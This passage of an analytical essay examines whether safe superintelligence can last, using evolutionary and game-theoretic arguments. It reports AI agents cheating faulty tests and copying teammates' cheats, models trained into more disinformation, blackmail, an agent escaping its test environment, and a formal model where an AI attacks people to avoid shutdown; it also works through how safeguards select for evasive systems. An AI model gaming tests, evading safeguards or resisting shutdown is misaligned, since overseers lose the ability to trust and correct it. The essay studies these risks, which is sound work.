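| Task and problem | Qwen's win rate | Qwen's problem messages | Llama's win rate | Llama's problem messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
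| Elections: populist rhetoric | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Across both versions, problem messages became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. The two exceptions were for disinformation in Llama's social media posts. The study's most quoted figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, so more than 95% of its posts still contained none.

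The simulated customers seem to have been a reasonable stand-in for real ones. El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches, and people preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%.

It's less clear that dishonesty helped Qwen win. In the first version of the sales task, the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but its win rate was only 50.1%. Comparing a model before and after training can't show whether false pitches won more often than true ones about the same product, which is what the covariance in the Price equation would measure here. Some of the increase may be a side effect of learning a more excitable style.

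Even so, this is a problem for the aviation analogy, because domestication protects people only from traits that the breeders can see. Nobody in the experiment wanted to select for lying, and most buyers would object to a false product description if they recognised it. But they judged the pitches on their appeal, and a few more false ones got through.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents that work together can copy each other directly. Boudry and Friederich count this as a reason to think that AI evolution is less Darwinian than biological evolution, because copying between agents mixes their lines of descent. Such copying also lets bad behaviour spread without anyone making a new model.

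*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on leading AI models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for checking its code was faulty, so correct code failed it. The agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could break the instructions and cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

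When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of their members' earlier submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted example of cheating raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra.

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated as well. They may have taken the record as a guide to what was allowed, or learned from it how to pass a test that nothing else had passed. The label clearly mattered, since adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But that rate is still very high,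 which suggests that seeing the method mattered too.

In this setting, Lewontin's conditions hold for the cheat itself, because versions of the code vary, agents copy what they see, and the faulty test selects for cheats. Vaid tracked the spread in 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. When the honest agents said nothing, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

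The habit didn't last, however. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's written notes, the rate was 39%, close to that of agents with an empty record. A trait that disappears when a conversation ends can do damage, but it can't build up over generations. It would last longer if developers trained new models on the accepted work of old ones, because the new models would then inherit the cheat.

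Honest agents could also slow the spread of cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning about the faulty test reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings worked much less well once the cheat had been accepted into the record.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This is good evidence for the dog-breeding argument, since one company seems to have produced a model that doesn't pick up this habit. However, all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. It is unknown how often such cheats arise and spread in ordinary business use.

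### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, *Evolvable AI* brought the dispute between Hendrycks and his critics to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry wrote it with the AI researcher Luc Steels. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. Evolvable AI, meaning AI that is copied with heritable variation, could exist in either.

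Selfish replication reliably produces cheating and parasitism in ecosystems, and it does so even among very simple programs. In Tierra, a simulated world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time, parasites evolved that exploited other programs. Müller and colleagues therefore expect danger well before AI matches human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of their paper, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

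They think some current research is moving towards an ecosystem. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to write altered versions and tests whether these do better. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of a letter to the journal, answers that humans chose the coding tests and so still decide which agents have descendants. Boudry is right about this example, because a program can vary by itself and remain domesticated as long as people control what counts as success.

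The biologists' most important argument is that imperfect control favors the AI systems best able to escape it, just as antibiotics kill most bacteria but leave the resistant ones. Suppose that one in 1,000 AI systems trying to copy themselves outside human control is of an evasive kind. If a safeguard stops 99% of the ordinary systems but only half of the evasive ones, evasive systems make up about 5% of those that escape. If the escaped systems reproduce and their descendants face the same safeguard, evasive systems make up about 71% of those that get through.

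Strengthening the safeguard reduces the number of escapes but makes the systems that escape more dangerous on average. If it stops 99.9% of the ordinary systems and still only half of the evasive ones, escapes fall from about 10,500 per million attempts to 1,500, but a third of the escaped systems are now evasive. Strengthening the safeguard is still worthwhile, because improving it is the only way to reduce the number of evasive systems that escape, and a perfect safeguard would let none out. This is why Müller and colleagues want human control over the reproduction of AI to be centralised and complete.

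Unlike instrumental convergence, natural selection could keep producing new dangers indefinitely, which supports the claim that safety can't last. But this argument depends on escaped systems reproducing, just as antibiotic resistance builds up because surviving bacteria divide. If developers catch an escape, delete the copies and go back to the original model, the next attempt starts from the beginning and no adaptations accumulate.

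Boudry agrees that feral AI would be very hard to wipe out and thinks that some will probably get loose eventually. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) also opens with the fact that people have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox. But Boudry expects an arms race that neither side wins, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI helping to hunt feral AI. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

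A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, which limits how deadly it can be and still survive. An invasive species that doesn't need the native species has no such limit. The brown tree snake, which probably reached Guam on a ship, wiped out most of the island's forest birds. Feral AI would be like a parasite if it needed people to make its chips and run its power stations, but more like the snake if it could do these things itself.

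A reader of Boudry's essay made a better point in its favour. Stray dogs that have bred freely for generations still tend to act like dogs rather than wolves, because they started with genes shaped by human breeding. An AI that escaped would likewise start with the dispositions its developers had trained into it. Selection would take time to wear these away, though perhaps not much if each generation lasted an hour.

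### Does selecting for intelligence weaken control?

Müller and colleagues also reject the comparison with farm animals. Farmers selected sheep for wool and cows for milk, and neither trait helps an animal escape. Developers select AI for intelligence, which is the advantage that lets humans control other species.

Chess computers, Boudry's counterexample, are too narrow to be much evidence about systems that can write software and persuade people. Claude's blackmail rate, which fell to zero as the models improved, is better evidence that capability and control can increase together if developers select for both. A remaining worry is that developers can measure capability much more reliably than a disposition that appears only in rare or unwatched situations.

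No single breeder controls AI. Anyone can download an open model and modify it, and even if its developer selected for docility, platforms may later select for engagement, and criminals may select for the ability to get past filters. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than animal breeding. Boudry replies that thousands of independent farmers produced the breeds of medieval Europe, and that varied tastes make it less likely that all AI will develop in the same dangerous direction. When a cigarette company makes its product more addictive, the harm comes from human greed rather than blind evolution.

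This distinction makes sense in biology but is less useful for safety, because the addictive product spreads no matter who is to blame. It matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since a government can use fines and laws to change a company's behavior but not a virus's.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that a lack of certainty is no reason to delay precautions when the worst outcome might be the collapse of society. They add that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. A fault that appears once in a million uses has a 99% chance of escaping 10,000 tests, but it would appear about 1,000 times in a billion uses. Dog breeders have an advantage because no two dogs are quite alike, whereas every copy of a model has the same fault.

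The reply also points out that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests. Müller and colleagues think this makes the move to an ecosystem possible, but they don't regard it as evolution yet.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that caution can also do harm. Opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution, and opposition to genetically modified rice left children without a source of vitamin A. He also argues that language models don't deceive in the biological sense, because their survival doesn't depend on whether a particular lie works. That is often true of a single conversation, but less true of a model whose developers will retrain or withdraw it if they discover what it does when unwatched.

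Both sides think that blind evolution among AI systems would be dangerous, and both want to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. They disagree about how close the danger is, and neither has a measurement that would settle the question.

### Measuring how evolvable a system is

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody defines where one ends and the other begins. Their letter to the same journal proposes checking an AI system for five properties:

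- It can start new copies of itself without human help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something changes them, such as retraining or self-modification.
- Something selects among the results, such as test scores, sales or the ability to avoid detection.
- It can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or a cloud computing account.

Vaid's teams met most of the conditions for evolution. Their shared record kept old code, the agents produced new versions, and the faulty test selected among them. But the agents couldn't make more agents, and the record mattered only while they worked on the same problem. An assessment like this would place the teams below the level at which a lasting lineage can form, and would show which missing condition a company should be cautious about adding.

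Rana and Singh also want developers to keep records of each system's ancestry, including its prompts, memories and any models merged into it. They would forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and would require shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions before release. The ancestry records could help investigators after an accident. Researchers could also use them to see whether systems that are harder to correct leave more descendants, and how often retraining removes that trait. The Price equation requires both measurements, which nobody has yet.

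## Game theory: conflict with AI and races between developers

Natural selection can favour selfish systems without anyone planning ahead, whereas game theory studies players who choose by predicting what the others will do. Critics of safe superintelligence apply game theory to two conflicts. The first is between people and a capable AI with different goals, where each side has a reason to attack first. The second is the race between companies and countries to build AI, which the most careful ones seem bound to lose.

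### Why each side might strike first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein built what they believe is the first formal model of conflict between humans and advanced AI. The AI in their model has goals that conflict at least partly with people's, and it can predict how people will act. It has moderate power, meaning that people can't reliably control it but it can't be sure of beating them.

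Today's law treats such an AI as property, so its owner may switch it off or retrain it at will. The owner has a reason to do so even if the AI is only somewhat misaligned, because an AI whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI can foresee this, and also that the police and the army would side with the owner. To be secure, it would have to disempower everyone who might intervene. People can foresee that too, which gives them a reason to act against the AI early.

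Salib and Goldstein reduce this to two players, each of which can attack the other or ignore it. An attack by humans includes switching the AI off or retraining it. An attack by the AI is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals. These are the payoffs in thousands, with the AI's first:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
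| AI ignores humans | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If humans attack, it gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. So attacking is better for the AI whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. Both attack and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off.

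Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order depends on the assumptions that the winner takes whatever survives, that fighting destroys a lot, and that striking first beats waiting. These assumptions are plausible for some conflicts and wrong for others. If a war would wreck the chip factories the AI needs, for example, peace might be worth more to it than victory. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could fit, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

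### The conflict is an assumption

Because the model assumes an AI whose goals conflict with ours, it can show what might happen if alignment fails, but not that alignment is impossible.

Suppose the AI also cares about people, and values each unit of their payoff at a fraction *a* of a unit of its own. If people leave it alone, holding back is worth 3 + 3*a* to the AI and attacking is worth 5, so it holds back if *a* is at least two-thirds. If people attack, holding back is worth 5*a* and attacking is worth 1 + *a*, so it holds back if *a* is at least a quarter. When *a* is above two-thirds, holding back is therefore the AI's best choice whatever people do. It will even let people "attack" it, which in this model includes an ordinary shutdown. This is what designers of AI that accepts correction are trying to achieve.

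*The Competitive Engines of AGI-Induced Extinction*, a chapter from a book on superintelligence, argues that even a benevolent AI would strike first, because some people would always want to destroy it and it must survive to help. Like the medical AI facing the hospital administrator, such an AI would act this way only if it gave little weight to people's decision to switch it off.

### How the future can keep the peace

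Opponents who will meet again have a reason to cooperate, because cheating now can lead to conflict later. Suppose the players choose in every round whether to cooperate or cheat, and each cooperates until the other cheats, then never again. Let T be the payoff for exploiting a cooperative partner, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual conflict. Let δ be how much a player values the next round compared with this one. It combines the player's patience with the chance that there will be a next round.

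Cooperating for ever is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating now is worth T at once and then P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperation is therefore at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A player who values the next round at least half as much as this one will keep the peace.

A stronger AI loses less in a fight, so its own P rises:

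| What the AI gets from mutual conflict (P) | How much it must value the next round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 |
| Above 3 | No value is enough |

Above 3, the AI does better in a permanent conflict than in peace, so the threat of conflict no longer deters it. Human patience can't make up for this, because peace needs both players. A strong AI also needs to expect many more rounds to keep the peace. If a company replaces its models every three months, a model that cares only about its own future has little reason to build good relations. A model that expects its successor to share its goals might still do so.

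A worse problem is that the threat of retaliation works only if the victim survives to carry it out, and the attacks that worry Salib and Goldstein are meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate. To deter such an attack, peace must be worth more to the attacker than everything it could seize by winning.

### Rights and trade as a remedy

Salib and Goldstein propose to make peace more valuable by giving AI systems the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing power. Courts can enforce ordinary deals like this, but an agreement between humans and AIs not to attack each other would be worthless, because after a serious breach there might be no court left to enforce it.

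In one example, each deal earns each side 3 units, while a successful surprise attack earns the attacker 5,000 once. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more from trade than it would have from the attack.

They argue that a simpler right, such as a right not to be deleted, would be much less reliable. Such a right takes value from people and gives it to the AI, so the AI may doubt that people will honour it. It also works only for some payoffs. To keep the peace, the transfer must give the AI more than 1,000 when people exploit the AI, and still leave people with more than 3,000. That is possible if a one-sided attack yields 5,000, but not if it yields 3,999.

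The count of 1,667 deals ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more deals are needed, but that holds only if the AI is very patient. If the AI values each deal 0.999 times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − 0.999) = 3,000, which is less than 5,000. The AI's discount factor δ has to be at least 0.9994 per deal. With one deal a day, that means valuing next year at about 80% of this year, which isn't demanding. With ten deals a year, it means about 99.4%, so trade has to be large and frequent compared with what there is to steal.

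Trade can also offset the AI's growing strength by raising R in the repeated game. If P is 2.9 and trade raises R from 3 to 4 while T stays at 5, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.48. Trade can therefore preserve a peace that the AI's strength had almost ended. It stops working if P rises above 4, or if people run out of things to sell and R falls. If both sides can foresee this, people have a reason to attack while they are still stronger, and the AI has a reason to expect the attack. Salib and Goldstein hope that trade avoids this problem because it enriches everyone, but they accept that cooperation is impossible with an arbitrarily powerful AI.

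The crux is how soon people would run out of things to sell. Salib and Goldstein's main answer is comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can do either 1,000 units of research or 10 units of server maintenance in an hour, and a person can do only one unit of maintenance. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 100 units of research for each unit of maintenance it does. It therefore gains by paying a person anything less than the value of that research to do the maintenance instead.

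This is sound economics if the person would be there anyway, but people also use land and energy. If the energy that supports one maintenance worker could run another copy of the AI, the AI might gain more by taking the energy than by hiring the worker. Salib and Goldstein mention this possibility and reply that a powerful AI might solve its energy shortage by building fusion reactors. That would help while energy stayed plentiful, but an AI with unlimited demand for computing might use up any supply.

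*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) gives a more optimistic account of an AI that is too strong to punish. If several such AIs compete for what people produce, people can move away from the greediest. If one AI has everyone trapped but cares about the long run, it should take only part of what people make, because they produce more when they can keep some of it. Even an AI with no lasting stake in humanity can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so people could refuse to produce more than they need to live on unless it compensates them first. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

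These are good reasons to think that a powerful, misaligned AI would not necessarily doom humanity. But they all depend on human output being worth more to the AI than the resources people use. Being ruled by an AI that spares people out of self-interest also wouldn't count as safe for anyone who, like Altman and Brockman, thinks safety requires human control.

Even when trade is worth more than attacking, peace isn't guaranteed. The game becomes a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. If one side expects an attack, it does best to attack too. Suppose lasting trade is worth 6,000 to the AI and the other payoffs are unchanged. The AI should trade only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 50%. That threshold falls to about 9% if trade is worth 5,100 and rises to about 83% if it is worth 10,000.

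Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while AIs are still too weak to be dangerous, to show that people mean to cooperate. They would withhold privacy and the right to make copies, and penalise AIs that use their wealth to gain power over people. Those limits are important because an AI with money and contracts has two of the things it would need to operate without human help.

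### A race between developers

People have to build an AI before it can threaten or trade with them, and the builders are playing a game of their own. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety. It has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
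- µ is how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.
- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

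The simplest case to solve is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Every team then chooses the same s and wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/µ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster is now ε higher, which costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

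s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if µ is at least en. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases where each team knows its own capability and where everyone knows everything. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
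|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, it also becomes more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader has to take risks to stay ahead if it knows a rival is close.

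There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk of disaster, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. When µ and e are both low, making every team's capability public can be safer than having each team know only its own.

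The percentages are illustrations, since nobody can measure µ or e for real companies. The model is useful for showing what the danger depends on. It assumes that safety always slows a team down, that nobody punishes carelessness and that the race has a single winner, any of which could be false.

### Must competition eliminate aligned systems?

*The Competitive Engines of AGI-Induced Extinction* makes a much stronger claim than Armstrong and colleagues. It says that the most reckless companies "will inevitably outperform those committed to responsibility", because safeguards always reduce performance, rivals will always skip them, and no government could enforce a ban. If this is right, an aligned superintelligence might exist for a while but would lose to systems without its restraints.

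Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give a more careful version. Firms may want to keep people in charge of important decisions, but people are slow, and rivals that let AI decide will be faster and cheaper. They expect competition to push firms to stop having people make these decisions, and think one AI may eventually dominate the others.

The word "inevitably" requires a safety tax that never goes away and an absence of enforcement. Suppose 90% of AI systems are aligned, and that in each round of competition people make 95 copies of an aligned system for every 100 of a careless one. The aligned share then changes as follows:

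| | After 50 rounds | After 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The 5% tax is permanent | 41% | 0.03% |
| The tax is permanent but only 1% | 84% | 55% |
| The tax starts at 5% and halves every ten rounds | 81% | 81% |
| The tax stays at 5%, but authorities remove 6% of careless systems each round | 94% | 99% |

A permanent tax, however small, eventually eliminates aligned systems. But if the tax shrinks fast enough, its total effect is limited, and moderate enforcement reverses their decline even if the tax never shrinks.

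Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. Some safety work makes a product better, since customers don't want an agent that ignores instructions or cheats on its tests. But waiting for human approval slows an AI down, and this part of the tax could grow as AI improves. If an AI can do a day's work in a minute, it loses 60 days of work while it waits an hour for a person to check what it did. Whether this part of the tax grows depends largely on whether AI can do much of the checking.

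There is also some enforcement already. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the US government twice restricted or delayed access to leading AI models within five weeks in the summer of 2026. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all published calls for regulation in the same period. The two interventions are evidence against the claim that governments can't or won't act, though two interventions in one country are far from a reliable system.

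However, the critics don't need such a strong claim. In the race model, one careless winner is enough to cause a disaster, even if every other team is building something safe. So people may not survive the competition even if aligned systems can.

### Agreements, liability and a leader with a margin

The developers describe their own position in similar terms. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow down, but didn't ask for an immediate pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reason that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to coordinate don't exist yet.

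Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the usual term for the race between AI developers, but the race might be a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would race even if it knew the others had slowed, so an agreement needs penalties. In a stag hunt, each company would prefer to slow if it were sure the others would too, so reliable information might be enough. We can't tell which it is from the companies' public statements, because a company that planned to cheat would sign them too.

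Verification helps in either case, and the repeated game shows how much. Suppose companies agree to slow down, each round is a month, and the payoffs are again 5, 3 and 1. A company that can cheat in secret for k months gets 5 in each of them, so cooperation now requires δ^k to be at least 0.5. If a company thinks there is a 10% chance each month that the race will be over for good, its δ is 0.9. It keeps the agreement if the others would catch it within six months (0.9^6 = 0.53), but breaks it if it could hide its cheating for seven (0.9^7 = 0.48).

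Inspections are also difficult because the evidence that proves compliance may help rivals. The evaluation organisation METR faced this problem when it studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

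That is a reasonable worry, given what Armstrong and colleagues found about information. An inspector who sees everything and publishes only whether a company has kept to the agreement could avoid much of the danger, but the other companies would have to trust the inspector. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations access like that of its own risk assessors. The evaluators would track how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides up its computing power.

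Liability works without an agreement between rivals. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and makes a $1 billion accident two percentage points less likely. A company that would have to pay for the accident saves $20 million on average, which is more than the precaution costs. If victims could trace only a quarter of such accidents to the company, it would save just $5 million and skip the precaution. Courts could correct this by making the company pay four times the damage whenever victims trace an accident to it. Salib and Goldstein cite proposals by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil for strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it wasn't negligent, and for punitive damages.

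No company could pay the damages for a catastrophe that killed millions, though, and nobody could sue after extinction, so liability deters the worst accidents least. Heavy damages for smaller accidents with the same causes would partly solve this problem, because they would make companies fix those causes early.

A leader that is far enough ahead can afford to be careful even without outside help. Let Δ be the gap in capability between the top two teams when everyone's capability is known. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e). It prefers to stay behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader can choose

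s = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.3. Halving the enmity doubles it to 0.6. Trust between rivals can therefore do as much for safety as a longer lead, and it has the advantage that every team can work towards it at once.

Leads may be hard to keep. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones that anyone can download, to keep getting closer to today's best. That would raise n and shrink Δ.

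### The capability limits proposed in late 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed an agreement of this kind. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the idea when Pachocki first suggested it, and Altman and Brockman took it up a week later. Under their plan, AI companies would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A company could pass a limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. As Constantin reports, they say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" after an agent escaped from its test environment.

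Setting a limit requires a measure, and OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. Lower values of either mean better predictions, and both apply to a model after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning.

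Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three problems with using it as a limit. Loss doesn't capture anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Companies can also change the measured loss by altering the training data or the test format. Finally, a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

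Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models illustrate the first problem:

| Model | Loss | Score on a general capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

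The third problem may be the most serious. In the race model, limiting one way of getting ahead leaves teams free to compete in all the others. During reinforcement learning, copies of o3 increasingly sided with their grader against users and OpenAI's leadership. A limit on loss alone could therefore speed up reinforcement learning, the part of training that most needs care.

This objection is to the measure, not the agreement. Pachocki had suggested limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. He also offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. For now, each company calculates loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the numbers.

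Enforcement is the harder problem, because Altman and Brockman named no inspector and no penalty. Amodei's proposals for legislation would fill some of this gap. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as including outside audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A law could impose these on every developer in one country, so no company there would have to trust its rivals. Developers elsewhere would still need a reason to join. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon find out how hard it is to get all the leading developers to agree on how to slow down.

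## Whether good values could last

Suppose developers build a superintelligence that cares about people and accepts their authority. Two of the critics' own arguments lead to opposite predictions about whether those values would last. According to the argument from instrumental goals, they should last, because a capable agent protects its goals. An agent that wants people to flourish can expect less flourishing if it comes to want something else. But the evolutionary argument holds that anything that copies itself changes over time, which implies that good values should gradually be lost.

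Both claims can be true, because even if every AI system passes on its goals perfectly, the systems that care about people become a shrinking share of the population when indifferent ones multiply faster, as in the earlier example of a permanent safety tax. In the Price equation, goal preservation removes the second term, which measures changes during copying, but leaves the first, which measures selection.

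So good values last if they are copied accurately enough, and if the systems that hold them spread about as fast as those that don't, or can stop the others from spreading. If either condition fails for long enough, the values decay.

### The argument that machines drift towards their own needs

Ellen and Landry think that even a single superintelligence would fail the first condition. Their argument, as Ellen sets it out in *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, has roughly these steps:

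1. An AI that keeps itself going without humans must keep replacing worn-out hardware, which takes mines, refineries and factories.
2. The parts and the code stored in them vary, and some variants do more than others to get themselves kept or copied.
3. So selection acts on these variants, even inside one centralised system.
4. Making and running hardware suits conditions that would kill people.
5. So selection favours variants that push the world towards those conditions.
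6. No controller can predict and correct enough of these effects to keep people alive indefinitely.
7. So people eventually die out, whatever goals the AI started with.

Ellen defends step 3 by pointing out that denying it requires assuming that none of quadrillions of variants ever has the slightest advantage. That is convincing, but it establishes very little, because selection can occur without mattering. Suppose one part in a million carries a variant that leaves 3% more copies than the rest. The variant needs about 470 generations to reach half the population. That takes more than 2,300 years if parts last five years, or 18 years if the AI replaces them every two weeks. An inspection that catches just 3% of the variant's copies in each generation stops it from spreading.

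Ellen would reject the fixed 3% because a variant that helps in one setting can do harm in another, and would add that software can spread across existing hardware in milliseconds. Both points are fair. If a variant's effect depends on the setting, the outcome is harder to predict, though not obviously worse. Fast copying helps repairs spread quickly as well as faults.

Ellen's example for step 4 is melting silicon ore at 1,400°C. But factories already keep such conditions indoors, so step 5 holds only if some variants gain by spreading them outdoors. Some might, for instance by taking farmland for solar panels.

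Step 6 is the weakest premise. Ellen describes control as a loop in which a controller detects what is happening, models it, simulates the effects, compares them with what people need and makes a correction. Each stage misses some harmful effects. If each of the five handled 99% of those that reached it, about 5% would get through, and Ellen expects selection to pick out the lethal ones among them.

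This overstates how much a controller has to predict. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without having to predict draughts. A superintelligence could likewise track oxygen, temperature and food supplies, and respond when they changed, whatever the cause. It would fail only if harm came too fast to reverse or didn't affect anything it measured. Ellen usefully asks whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary, but estimates neither. Ellen would accept some risk of extinction, provided it was guaranteed to stay below a low ceiling over, say, 500 years. A ceiling of 1% would require an average yearly risk of no more than about 0.002%.

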